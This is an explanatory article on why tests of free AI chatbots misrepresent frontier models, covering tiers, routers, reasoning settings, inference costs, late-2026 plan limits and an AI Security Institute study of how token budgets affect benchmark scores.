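# Free and Frontier AI Models: Why Capability Comparisons Mislead and How to Test the State of the Art Fairly

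## What is being tested when people test "AI"?

AI companies offer many different systems under a few product names. The most capable systems at a given date are called frontier models, and anyone who uses the term has to specify whether it includes models closed to the public. Most people instead use a company's free version, which is usually smaller, sometimes older, and often tuned for speed. Teachers, journalists and researchers test the free version too, and when it fails they may report the failure as a fact about "AI" or "language models". A conclusion about AI in general that rests on tests of particular models is a class-level claim. Some of these claims are true, but a test of one system supports them only to the extent that the system resembles the others, and even systems with the same product name can differ greatly.

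### Two groups of users

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described the problem in December 2023. When he asked audiences who had used the free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, almost every hand went up, but almost no one raised a hand when he asked who used GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. Free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which several competitors had already matched. Mollick had come to think that by making the "bad" AI free, OpenAI was causing most people to miss why a minority of users thought the technology was so important.

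A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence about the public, and price was not the only barrier to using GPT-4 even then. According to the same post, Microsoft's Bing offered GPT-4 for free in 169 countries. But Bing's default mode, also its most popular, did not use GPT-4, so people had to select "Precise" or "Creative" to get it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a longer version of the argument on X in April 2026. He joined the rival laboratory Anthropic a month later, according to Axios's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Part of his argument concerns recency and tier (the level of service or model size that a company sells at a given price). He thought many people had tried ChatGPT's free tier some time in the previous year and based their view of AI on that, while others paid for coding agents, which can run commands and edit files on a computer,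 and used them professionally. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* identifies the second group's models as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, used in the programs Codex and Claude Code.

Karpathy says the two groups talk past each other because both are right about what they saw. ChatGPT's voice mode answered badly when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. At the time it ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI has since replaced it. In the same month, OpenAI's paid Codex could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

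Karpathy's other point applies even to people who pay. He argued that recent gains have been concentrated in technical fields where a computer can check the answer. One reason is a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A test suite can mark code this way, but nothing comparable exists for a well-judged letter. Karpathy wrote in November 2025 that the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and earn a reward for the good ones (excerpted in Willison, 2025). In his later review of the year, also quoted by Willison (2025), he described the method as a major new stage of training. The companies also put most of their effort into coding because business customers value it highly. So someone who pays for the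 best model but uses it for travel tips and help with emails may see little of what has impressed programmers.

Neither Mollick nor Karpathy measured how many people base their opinion of AI on the model they happened to try. Some people oppose AI for other reasons. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) distinguishes doubters, who still think of glitchy chatbots, from resisters, who understand the technology and want no part of it. Mollick also wrote in One Useful Thing in July 2026 that the free models were good enough for a recipe, a letter or a low-stakes question. A researcher studying the answers most people get to such questions should test the free model, because that is the one most people use.

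### The parts of a tested system

A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text will continue. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, starts from this fact to explain the odder mistakes such models make. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Companies release models in families. According to the help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In August 2026, free ChatGPT users and subscribers to the paid Go plan got Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol.

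A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, whereas a product name can cover several versions. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol that August, it changed the version in ordinary chats but left a different one, under the same name, in its Work and Codex agents. The name "GPT-5" had been even less specific. Mollick noted in *Mass Intelligence* that it referred to both a family of quite different models and the router, the software that chose which of them would answer a given message. Two people who had both "asked GPT-5" could therefore have received answers from different models.

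Everything else that surrounds the model in a test is its configuration:

- Reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates for itself before it answers. Product menus usually label it "thinking".
- Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.
- A harness, or scaffold, is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps.
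- The prompt is the text that the model receives, including any instructions that a company adds out of the user's sight.
- Sampling settings govern how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Because of them, one prompt can produce different answers on different runs.
- A token budget caps how much the model may read and write on one task.

The harness is important but easy to overlook. In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Mollick (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 in a chat window with the same model working for hours inside Claude Code, and judged the two fundamentally different to use. Elicitation means adjusting any of these settings to get a model to show what it can do.

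### Older, smaller, or set to do less

A tested system can fall short of the best one in age, size or configuration. An older model may have been at the frontier when it was released. A smaller model can be as new as the best in its family, but the company built it to be cheap and fast. Even the best model can give a poor result if thinking was off, it had no tools, or the budget ran out. Configuration is the only one of these shortfalls that a tester can often fix without changing models.

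A newer, smaller model can outperform an older, larger one. In early 2025 One Useful Thing recommended Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the older, larger Claude 3 Opus because it consistently did better. Paying for access also doesn't guarantee that someone is using the strongest model. One Useful Thing reports company figures showing that, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 7% of OpenAI's paying customers regularly selected o3, its strong reasoning model. The model names probably contributed, since the menu also offered the much less capable 4o, which sounds like a higher number.

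A free service can also fall short in several ways at once. In late 2023 a ChatGPT subscriber got a better model than a free user, along with web browsing, image generation and data analysis. Anyone who compared the two services was changing the model and the tools together, and could not have told how much each contributed to any difference in results.

### One question, four systems

The car-wash question started with a Mastodon user who told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

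In early 2026, Felix Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He works for Opper, which sells access to many models through one gateway. He added no instructions, left every setting at the provider's default, and made the models choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. Four of the models, all with OpenAI's GPT name, gave the following results.

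| System | Compared with GPT-5 | Correct in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Older | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Smaller, same generation | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 0 |

Someone who tried only GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini would have concluded that GPT models cannot answer this correctly, but GPT-5 was about as reliable as people are. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

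Neither age nor size explains GPT-5.2's result, but its configuration might. In May 2026, Christopher Horrocks tried a slightly different wording of the question in the consumer apps, as reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. On ChatGPT's paid Plus plan, GPT-5.2 answered wrongly with thinking off and correctly with it on. In Microsoft's Copilot it answered correctly even with thinking off, though Horrocks had added an instruction there not to search the web or the user's files. These were single attempts, and Wunderlich did not vary the thinking setting, so the default setting is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of age either, because GPT-4o was not built to reason at length before answering. Ten runs is also a small sample, so a model that answers correctly one time in five will still score zero in about one of every nine such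 batches.

The prompt alone can change a model's score from 100% to 0%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the distance set at 100 meters. Given only a short instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result in order, the model answered correctly in 20 out of 20 runs, and then in 100 out of 100. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind commercial products use, the model answered correctly in 6 out of 20 runs with one such prompt and 0 out of 20 with another.

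Frontier models also fail problems like the car-wash question, so "you used the free model" does not explain every video of such a failure. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 problems they wrote on the same pattern, in which numbers and practical details distract from a condition that makes the task impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 did best but avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%. Both beat their immediate predecessors. The percentages overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers kept the problems that a strong model had already failed. They also found that models which failed could often supply the missing common sense once the distracting task was removed, and that a better prompt closed much of the gap. They therefore attribute the weakness to elicitation rather than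 competence. The results do not show how GPT-6 would do, since OpenAI brought it to ordinary chats only in October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

A test measures a configured system on its evaluation date, the day someone ran the test, which can be long before publication. Wunderlich's zero for GPT-5.2 is a result for one model, through one company's gateway, at default settings, with two permitted answers, in early 2026. In his notes on method for *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks calls the exercise "a snapshot in time, not a verdict", and he records each later rerun as a separate entry. A headline about what "AI" cannot do is a claim about every system in the class, including those the tester never tried and those released since. To justify that claim, a writer needs a further argument about how the tested system relates to the others.

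## Why do free and paid users get different systems?

Free and paid users get different systems mainly because of cost. Serving a web page to one more visitor costs a company almost nothing, but a language model has to compute every answer from scratch. A long answer from a large model can take a thousand times as much computing as a short answer from a small one. Most people who use the big chatbots pay nothing, so the companies give them systems that are cheap to run, and either charge for the expensive ones or limit how much people can use them.

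### What an answer costs to produce

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. To generate one token, a computer does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter in use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the usual estimate for training, which is six operations per parameter for each token of text. Two of the six run the model on the text, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Answering a question needs only the first two, so an answer of *T* tokens from a model with *N* parameters in use takes about 2 × *N* × *T* operations. The true figure is somewhat higher because the model also relates each new token to the text before it, which takes more operations as the conversation gets longer.

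Reasoning increases *T* because each reasoning token costs as much as an answer token, even if the app hides the reasoning.

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the sizes in this example are invented. A small model with 10 billion parameters gives a 200-token answer, roughly one long paragraph. A large model using 200 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer.

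| | Small model, short answer | Large model, reasoned answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |
| Tokens generated | 200 | 10,500 | 52.5 |
| Operations | 4 trillion | 4,200 trillion | 1,050 |

The gap is smaller at real prices but still very large. Developers pay by the token to connect a model to their own software through its API. Google charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 at $10 and $50, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. With a 100-token question, the short answer would cost $0.00165 on Hydrogen and the long one about $0.53 on Fable 5, or roughly 320 times as much. Twenty dollars would buy about 12,000 of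 the short answers or 38 of the long ones. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since Fable's price per token is less than seven times Hydrogen's. These prices include whatever margin each company takes, so they may differ from the companies' own costs.

The cost of a token also depends on how many people the company serves at once. For each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the small model takes up 10 gigabytes and the chip can fetch 3,000 gigabytes a second. Each fetch then takes about 3.3 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 300 tokens a second, and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. If the server works on 100 users' replies together, which engineers call batching, each fetch produces one token for every user, and the cost per token falls almost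 a hundredfold.

The saving has a limit. Each conversation adds its own stored data for the chip to fetch, and eventually the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. Each pass then slows down, and so does everyone's reply. Unlike the tokens of a reply, the tokens of a question all exist from the start, so the model can process them together. This helps explain why both price lists above charge five times as much for output as for input.

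Some customers will pay for faster replies. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the standard price. OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate, according to the company's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. Among the individual plans, only the $500-a-month version of ChatGPT Pro includes it, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Providers can speed up replies by using smaller batches or faster hardware.

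### Ways to make answers cheaper

A company can start by building a smaller model. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the output of a large "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the running cost, but it can store fewer rare facts and tends to do worse on problems unlike its training examples. Developers also vary widely in how efficiently they train small models. Mertens and colleagues found that some get up to 61 times as much out of a given amount of training compute as others do.

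Another approach, called a mixture of experts, keeps the model large but uses only part of it for each token. Developers divide much of the network into blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. This reduces the computation accordingly, but the whole model still has to be held in memory. It also usually performs worse than a model of the same total size that uses all its parameters for every token.

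Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which halves or quarters the data the chip has to fetch. The small rounding errors often make little difference at 8 bits but can noticeably reduce quality at 4. A long chain of reasoning gives an error more chances to affect the result.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan pages don't give any model's parameter count or numerical precision, so users can't tell how much each company relies on these methods. The remaining savings are easier to see.

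Reasoning is the simplest to cut because doing so requires no change to the model. Google reports that Hydrogen, which has four thinking levels, scores 51 at the default "high" level and 54 at the maximum on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. However, OpenAI tells subscribers that a higher level does not always give a better result, and that its strongest model, Astra, can do better at low effort than the cheaper Sol does at high effort.

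The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In April 2026 Google gave free Gemini users 32,000 tokens, subscribers to its cheapest plan 128,000, and those on higher plans a million. Google equates a million tokens with about 1,500 pages, so the free window held fewer than 50. If Gemini missed a detail on page 150 of a free user's 200-page report, the cause might have been the plan's limit rather than the model's ability. Not every company saves money by giving free users a smaller window. Anthropic lists a window of up to a million tokens, depending on the model, for both its free and paid plans.

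A free plan may also have fewer tools. Free Claude users can search the web and have the model run code to create files, but they don't get Claude Code or the Research feature. A model without a search tool has to answer from what it learned in training, and one without a code tool has to do long calculations in text, where it makes more mistakes.

Finally, a company can use a router to send easy questions to a small model and reserve the large one for hard questions. This works well if the router classifies questions correctly. The car-wash question is short and casual, so a router might classify it as easy, yet small and quick models often get it wrong. Google took the choice of model away from free users in October 2026, leaving "Auto" as the only option in their menu, as Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. Since November, 凤凰网 reports,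 the system has decided from each prompt whether a free user gets Hydrogen. A tester who sends twenty questions to free Gemini may therefore get answers from two models and cannot control which model answers which question.

### What the plans offered in late 2026

The table below shows the main individual plans between 25 November and 5 December 2026. The details come mostly from the companies' pages, including OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. Work and Codex are OpenAI's agents.

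| Plan | Models | Reasoning options | Limits | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | A "Think" option | Unlimited everyday text messages; separate limits for files, data analysis and images | Wait for that tool's limit to reset, or upgrade |
| ChatGPT Plus | Up to GPT-6 Astra, in Work and Codex | Adjustable level in Work and Codex | In Work and Codex, roughly 5–45 Astra messages per five hours; weekly limits may also apply | Wait, use a saved reset, or pay for more |
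| ChatGPT Pro | Astra in Work and Codex, and in Chat as GPT-6 Pro | Adjustable level in Work and Codex | No five-hour limit in Work and Codex, but still an allowance | As for Plus |
| Claude Free | Sonnet, Haiku | Not in the plan comparison | Five-hour and weekly limits of unstated size | Wait, or upgrade |
| Claude Pro | Opus, Sonnet, Haiku; Fable at extra cost | Not in the plan comparison | Five-hour and weekly limits | Wait, or pay for more |
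| Claude Max and Ultra | All of these, with Fable for up to half the weekly limit | Not in the plan comparison | Weekly limit 5 times Pro's (Max) or 10 times (Ultra) | Pay for more; at the Fable limit, switching model also works |
| Gemini, free | Flash-Lite; Hydrogen when Auto selects it | Thinking levels | Standard five-hour and weekly limits | Wait, or upgrade |
| Google AI Plus | Hydrogen | Thinking levels | 2 times the free limits | Wait, or buy credits |
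| Google AI Pro | Argon or Neon | Thinking levels | 4 times the free limits | Wait, or buy credits |
| Google AI Ultra | Carbon, Neon | Thinking levels | 5 or 20 times Pro's limits | Wait, or buy credits |

The entry for Google AI Pro includes two models because Google's own pages listed different ones. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google brought Neon to Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 November. A week later, Google still advertised Argon to Pro subscribers on one plan page and offered them Neon on another.

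A subscriber's plan does not always determine which model they are using. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber can use Astra in Work and Codex, but GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in ordinary chats, requires a more expensive plan. A Plus subscriber who uses only the chat window would therefore never use the strongest model included in their subscription.

OpenAI's usage limits also suggest how much its models differ in cost. In five hours, a Plus subscriber can send roughly 5 to 45 messages to Astra or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, about 70 times as many. Part of the difference may be that people probably give Astra longer tasks. But if OpenAI has to limit its best model this tightly for paying customers, it can hardly offer free users unlimited access.

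Usage limits can cause a long test session to begin with one model and end with another. In June 2026, Plus subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which their chats switched to a mini version of the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In April 2026, Gemini users who reached the limit on a stronger model could continue the same chat with the Fast model. Free limits can also change with demand. In late 2025, Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* warned that this would affect how many messages free users could send.

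Free plans can get worse as well as better. Google brought Gemini 3.6 Flash to every user of the app on 21 July 2026, according to its *Release notes*. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that Google restricted free users to Flash-Lite, a lighter model, from 9 October. On 12 November, Google gave them access to Hydrogen for some prompts. Three people who tried free Gemini in August, October and late November would have used three different systems. OpenAI changed both the model and the message limit for its free users. In June they had limited access to GPT-5.5, then the main model in ChatGPT, and by December they had unlimited messages with the smallest version of GPT-5.6.

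In 2025, the typical ChatGPT user had no paid plan and didn't use a model that reasons before it answers. The Financial Times reported that October that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users were paying subscribers. Even fewer used reasoning models until OpenAI made them easier to reach. In August 2025, days after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. Some of the rise probably came from GPT-5's router, which could turn reasoning on without the user asking for it. These figures are more than a year old, and ChatGPT's free plan now has a "Think" option, so the share may well be higher today.

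### An advanced voice on an old model

The name and feel of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode can mislead users about how capable it is. Willison suspected that many people took it for the smartest version of ChatGPT because talking to a computer feels more futuristic than typing. He dated the underlying model to the GPT-4o era because the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. That answer isn't proof, since a model can be wrong about its own cutoff, but the voice mode's poor performance is consistent with an older model. Karpathy wondered whether OpenAI had half abandoned the product.

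Neglect may not fully explain why the voice system was weaker. Even a few seconds of silence feel awkward in a spoken conversation, so a voice product has little time for the reasoning that made the text models better. A model that listens and speaks may also need separate training, in which case releasing a better text model would not automatically improve it. The voice system's blunders circulated on Instagram, as Karpathy mentioned, and they make better videos than competent programming does. Clips recorded before OpenAI replaced the model show a system that people can no longer use.

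### How quickly free plans catch up

The best models remain expensive, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI (2025) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they are based on the least data. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

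Mertens and colleagues help explain why this happens. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They then estimated how much of each score came from the computing used in training, the release period, the developer and the individual model. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model

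Here *y* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Using ten times the computing adds 0.79 to this logarithm, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and would take a model from 50% to 69%. Progress that all developers shared over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times the computing.

The reduction in computing was even larger for a fixed score. After correcting the scores for guessing, the researchers looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15%. The computing required fell 50-fold over the period. About half of that reduction came from shared progress and half from techniques particular to individual companies. At the frontier, however, 80–90% of performance came from scale, and the computing used to train the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold. A free user may therefore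 get last year's best performance from a much smaller model, while the best available performance keeps improving.

This is strong evidence that capable models have become cheaper to train, but weaker evidence that their answers have become cheaper. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, but only the number of parameters directly affects the cost of generating each token. A developer can therefore spend as much on training a small model with much more text as on training a larger one, and still make every answer cheaper. A score of 15% is also a low threshold, and the data end before most of today's reasoning models appeared.

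Price trends suggest roughly how long a free plan takes to match a paid one's performance. Fable 5's output cost 6.7 times as much per token as Hydrogen's. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a company could offer Fable 5's level at Hydrogen's price after 10 to 14 months. At Epoch AI's rate of 40-fold a year for GPT-4-level performance on science questions, it would take about six months. The estimate assumes that the cheaper model needs no more tokens to do the same work. A small model that has to reason for longer would take more time to catch up.

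Google's free users waited only a month for a model that scored as high as Argon on one index. Argon reached paying users of the Gemini app on 13 October 2026, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Thirty days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. Hydrogen scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index against Argon's 50, and free users get it through Auto only when the router selects it. The higher score doesn't make Hydrogen better at everything, as 凤凰网 pointed out. Google recommends Argon and Carbon for hard problems that need long reasoning, and an average over several benchmarks can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks.

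How soon a free plan catches up also depends on what a company chooses to give away. Anthropic reserves Opus and Fable for paying users. Claude Pro included Fable 5 for a few weeks after its release, but since 19 July 2026 Pro subscribers have had to pay extra to use it.

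## How much does extra computing change the result?

Two people can test the same model and get different scores because one let it work for longer. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model can use, and many published scores come from a single, fairly small budget. A capability curve plots the score against the budget, so a reader can see whether the model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew such curves for seven benchmarks in June 2026. Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on two of them and almost nothing on others.

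### The institute's experiment

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran their main experiment on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted the first five benchmarks below. For the last two, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one benchmark and five on the other, bringing the total to 12 models.

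| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs by typing commands into a terminal | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve real software engineering problems | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Answer hard medical questions, marked against physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
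| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many disciplines | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Find a hidden "flag" by exploiting a security weakness | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

The main experiment used the same deliberately simple harness for every model, with two features to help models use the larger budgets. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part, so it could keep working beyond the limit of its context window. The model could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each one the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try something quite different. The run ended if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

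Each model made ten runs at every task outside cybersecurity, five in each of two conditions. In the first, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the second, it received feedback on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run stopped once an answer was fully correct. Each model made five runs at every cybersecurity task, all with the second kind of feedback.

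An agent typically rereads its whole history at every step, and these budgets count that reading, so 500 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens use 50 million tokens even if the agent writes very little. Some testers leave out the repeated reading. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, notes that on a logarithmic scale this choice moves a curve sideways without changing its shape. But two budgets of "10 million tokens" may allow very different amounts of work if only one of them counts the repeated reading.

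### Plateau or cut-off?

To draw a curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded two numbers for each run *i*: its final score *sᵢ*, and the number of tokens *κᵢ* it had used when it first reached that score. On most benchmarks the score is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. The curve for one run is then

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the benchmark's curve *S*(*t*) is the average over all runs. Suppose that a model makes five runs at a task and finds the answer after 400,000 tokens in one, 2 million in another and 6 million in a third, but never in the other two. *S*(*t*) is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A tester who stopped at 1 million would report 20%.

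This curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves therefore show the best answer a model reached at any point, which can be better than the one a user would have ended up with.

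A larger budget can even make the final result worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task called redshift-estimation, scored so that 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information about the task, agents' scores fell from −0.43 on a short budget to −0.71 on a long one, perhaps because the agents went further with a wrong approach. With some information, scores rose from −0.61 to −0.38. This is only one task, but a curve of best scores would hide a decline like this.

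To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a plateau means that the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points. On a small benchmark, very few runs can change whether a curve counts as a plateau. Each model made 60 runs at FrontierMath in each condition, so one solution in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, well above the 0.3-point threshold.

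If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, that score is a minimum estimate of its capability. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A flat curve is harder to interpret because the model may have stopped before it used up its token budget. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. More tokens would not have helped the repetitive runs in this harness, but a harness that prompted the model to try new approaches might have.

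Agents given long projects also tend to finish early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents spent less than half of their API budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by staff at the research non-profit METR, gives a similar example from PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small model. Several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

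### Gains beyond the usual budget

To measure what larger budgets added, McFadyen and colleagues first needed to know how many tokens testers normally allow. Of the 61 earlier sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they used their own runs to convert published time or turn limits into tokens, then took the top of the resulting range as the baseline for measuring gains. The last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

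| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

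The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the study raised that benchmark's computing budget by only about a third. Relative to the budget increase, models improved faster on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench had the largest increase, more than 600-fold, but its scores hardly changed.

The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models improved by much more than 12 points and others by very little. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, with 120 runs per model, so a gain of 11.7 points is 14 more successful runs. A single problem that a model never solved with the smaller budget but always solved with the larger one would account for 10 of those 14.

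AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives a much larger figure for software: performance rose by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because the post starts counting at 1 million tokens, while the paper starts at 7.3 million and 16 million. Most of the improvement happens in between. (The post does not specify whether 25% means percentage points or a proportional rise.)

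The relevant figure depends on the test's limits. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, which the researchers equate with about 473,000 and 16 million tokens. A 250-turn limit probably lowers the result very little, but a 50-turn limit could lower it a lot. TerminalBench's time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, so the 1.3-point gain probably understates how much the limit on a typical task lowers the result.

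AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. This fits the results for mathematics and cybersecurity, and it would explain why more tokens do little for a medical answer that the model cannot test. But McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible explanations for the HealthBench results. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the harness may be poorly suited to the task, or the automated marking may fail to detect further improvement.

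### Being told an answer is wrong

Repeated submissions improved results on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback on whether answers were correct made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 25.2 points after their first answer with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they gained 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

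A programmer can often give a model this kind of feedback by running tests. Someone who asks an expert question usually has no answer key, so the result without feedback is closer to what that person would get. The larger budget still added 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback.

Testers also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Ten short runs raised the average solve rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where an answer counted as solved if it scored above the median. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, the short runs added only about 3 points. Those tasks need a lot of work before there is anything to submit, and the short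 runs overtook the long one only near the top of the tested budgets.

Splitting the computing budget across separate runs sometimes lowered the newest models' scores. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved more FrontierMath problems in one long run than in ten short ones. Older models benefited more from starting over.

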